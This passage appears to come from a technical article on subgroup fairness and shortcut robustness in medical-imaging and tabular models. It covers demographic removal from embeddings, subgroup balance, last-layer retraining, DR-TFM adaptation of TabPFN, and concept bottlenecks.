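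Askari and Golnari seem to contradict this. They removed the linear information about age, race and sex from the embeddings, then measured underdiagnosis, the share of diseased X-rays that a model labels as normal. With BiomedCLIP, the gap in this rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points, with the younger patients still underdiagnosed more often. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The average AUROC for the findings fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

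The different measures could explain much of the disagreement. Linearly removing a category such as race subtracts nearly the same vector from every embedding in a group. If the final layer is linear and its weights stay fixed, every score in the group moves by the same amount. The ranking within the group cannot change, but the number of missed cases at a shared cut-off can change a lot. Kim and colleagues refit the weights, so their result for race was not guaranteed, but AUROC, which measures ranking, was still unlikely to show this kind of improvement.

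Age is a plausible example of such a shift. A model that treats youth as evidence of health will miss more disease in young patients, and removing age should reduce that error. But removing age can increase the error for older patients. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it. These results come from three training runs with small neural networks as final layers, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

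### When balanced data helps

The usual remedy for a poorly served group is to include more of its members in the training data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested when this works. The researchers kept the size of the training set fixed, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and refitted the model's final layer each time. The effect varied widely. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the refitting data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its final layer was refitted without them.

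The distance between groups in the embedding predicted the benefit better than a group's rarity in the original training data or the model's initial accuracy on that group, neither of which predicted it consistently. Alloula and colleagues measure this distance among patients with the same diagnosis, using total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between two groups, over all possible sets of embeddings, in the probability that a patient's embedding falls in the set. It is 0 if the groups' distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

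Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and two final layers learn from data that differ only in the mix of groups. The accuracy of the two layers on a group $a$ then satisfies

$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where the last term is the difference in overall accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and equal overall accuracy, changing the mix could alter a group's accuracy by at most 6 points. The bound works for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, which is the measure in their plots. For plain accuracy, it also requires the disease to be equally common in both groups.

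Observed effects are often only a few points, so the bound is loose, and the correlations are more useful in practice. In two radiology foundation models, the distance between groups correlated at 0.60 to 0.95 with the effect of changing the mix of groups in the data. Balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure raised subgroup accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference.

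A developer could measure the distances between groups in a frozen embedding before paying to collect more data. Even when the distance is small, performance may differ between groups for reasons that changing the mix of groups in the training data would not fix, such as blurred images or unreliable labels.

### Refitting the final layer

If the embedding contains the right information but the final layer relies on a shortcut, refitting that layer can be enough to correct this. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images have a mismatched background, so a network can do well by recognizing water.

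Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without any images of birds against mismatched backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when the same birds were shown against plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

To reduce reliance on shortcuts, deep feature reweighting discards the final layer and fits a logistic regression to the frozen features, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every combination of label and shortcut. The other tasks in the table are predicting hair colour, classifying the logical relation between sentences, and detecting toxic comments. All values are percentages.

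| Data set | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Average accuracy falls because the shortcut usually gave the right answer. The method also needs group labels, which *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out may be costly or raise privacy concerns.

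Some researchers then found that refitting helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old. To find out why, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both data sets and gave the comparison network the same total amount of data. Refitting clearly helped only when the new data was better balanced than the old. Methods that seemed to work without group labels had improved the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to images that the first network misclassified.

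The benchmarks may also be easier than real clinical data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

In a hybrid, the transparent component is already a separate final layer, so a hospital can refit it on a balanced sample with little computation. Refitting can change how much weight a score gets, but it cannot make the score more accurate for a group that the extractor represents poorly. Balancing the outcomes also inflates the predicted probabilities of rare diseases. The correction for EchoNext-Mini's scores, with $\pi$ set to the disease's real frequency, would remove much of that inflation.

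### Robust adaptation of tabular foundation models

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies a similar idea to TabPFN. In the version used there, the predicted probability is a weighted average of the training rows' labels. The paper's method, DR-TFM, keeps the embeddings fixed and changes only how TabPFN assigns these weights, by updating 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model).

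DR-TFM does not need group labels. It clusters the embeddings of training rows with the same outcome, treats each cluster as a group, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss in the worst group. In a simulation with two common and two rare groups, a typical row from a rare group got 23% of its weight from its own group before this adjustment and 56% after it.

| Prediction task | Worst group, TabPFN | Worst group, DR-TFM | Group average, TabPFN | Group average, DR-TFM |
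|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard data sets | 47.9 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| Income, same US state | 66.8 | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Income, different state | 64.2 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 78.5 |

The gains on income are much smaller and inconsistent. Within Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. The group average weights rare and common groups equally, so it does not measure how accuracy changed across the whole population.

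Each group here combines a trait with an outcome, so the worst group may just be people with a rare outcome. Lowering the cut-off for predicting that outcome would identify more of them without any adaptation. The main comparison does not include TabPFN with a lower cut-off, so a lower cut-off alone may explain part of the 25-point gain.

### Do named concepts help when conditions change?

A final layer whose only inputs are clinical concepts cannot directly use a hospital's logo or equipment. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) builds on this idea with KnoBo, a concept bottleneck for medical images whose prior knowledge comes from medical documents. It reports that KnoBo was significantly more robust than black-box models across two types of medical image and several kinds of shift. However, KnoBo needs data sets that combine medical images with text, which are hard to find for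 rare conditions.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that the concepts' meaning produced the robustness. A bottleneck can restrict the final layer whatever its concepts mean, and concept scores can leak information about the hospital. A bottleneck with the same number of irrelevant concepts would be a useful control, because random concepts performed well in the tests of ordinary image classification.

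In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language model proposes parts such as "long beak", a vision-language model marks them in the training images, and fine-tuning makes the image network rely more on those regions and less on the background. This improved robustness on five benchmarks, and marking concept regions worked better than outlining the whole object. The result supports naming the relevant parts during training, but the finished model has no bottleneck whose coefficients a person could read.

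### Finding a shortcut in the coefficients

Reading a model's coefficients can reveal a shortcut when the shortcut is a separate input. If a model for pneumonia has a large coefficient on "portable scanner", a radiologist will notice. But if the input is a pneumonia score from a network that had picked up on the word "portable", like the one Rudin describes, the score's coefficient would look sensible and would not reveal the shortcut.

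An additive model still offers something that a black box does not, because it can divide a gap between groups exactly among its inputs. Let $\bar f_{j,A}$ be the average height of curve $j$ among the sick patients in group $A$. The gap in average log-odds between the sick patients in two groups is then

$$\sum_j \big(\bar f_{j,A} - \bar f_{j,B}\big)$$

Suppose a model misses many sick patients under 65, and its total score for them averages 0.8 lower than for older sick patients. If the age term accounts for 0.2 of that gap, the atrial fibrillation score for 0.5 and everything else for 0.1, the atrial fibrillation score is the first thing to investigate. When several scores overlap, their combined contribution is more reliable than their individual contributions.

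The calculation can't show whether the low scores are a mistake, because younger patients may really have less atrial fibrillation. Checking this requires comparing younger and older patients who received the same diagnosis from a cardiologist. If 10% of younger patients without atrial fibrillation score above 0.3, compared with 40% of older ones, the score contains information about age or something related to it. Alloula and colleagues measure this distance between groups for a whole embedding, and estimating it for one named score takes far fewer patients.
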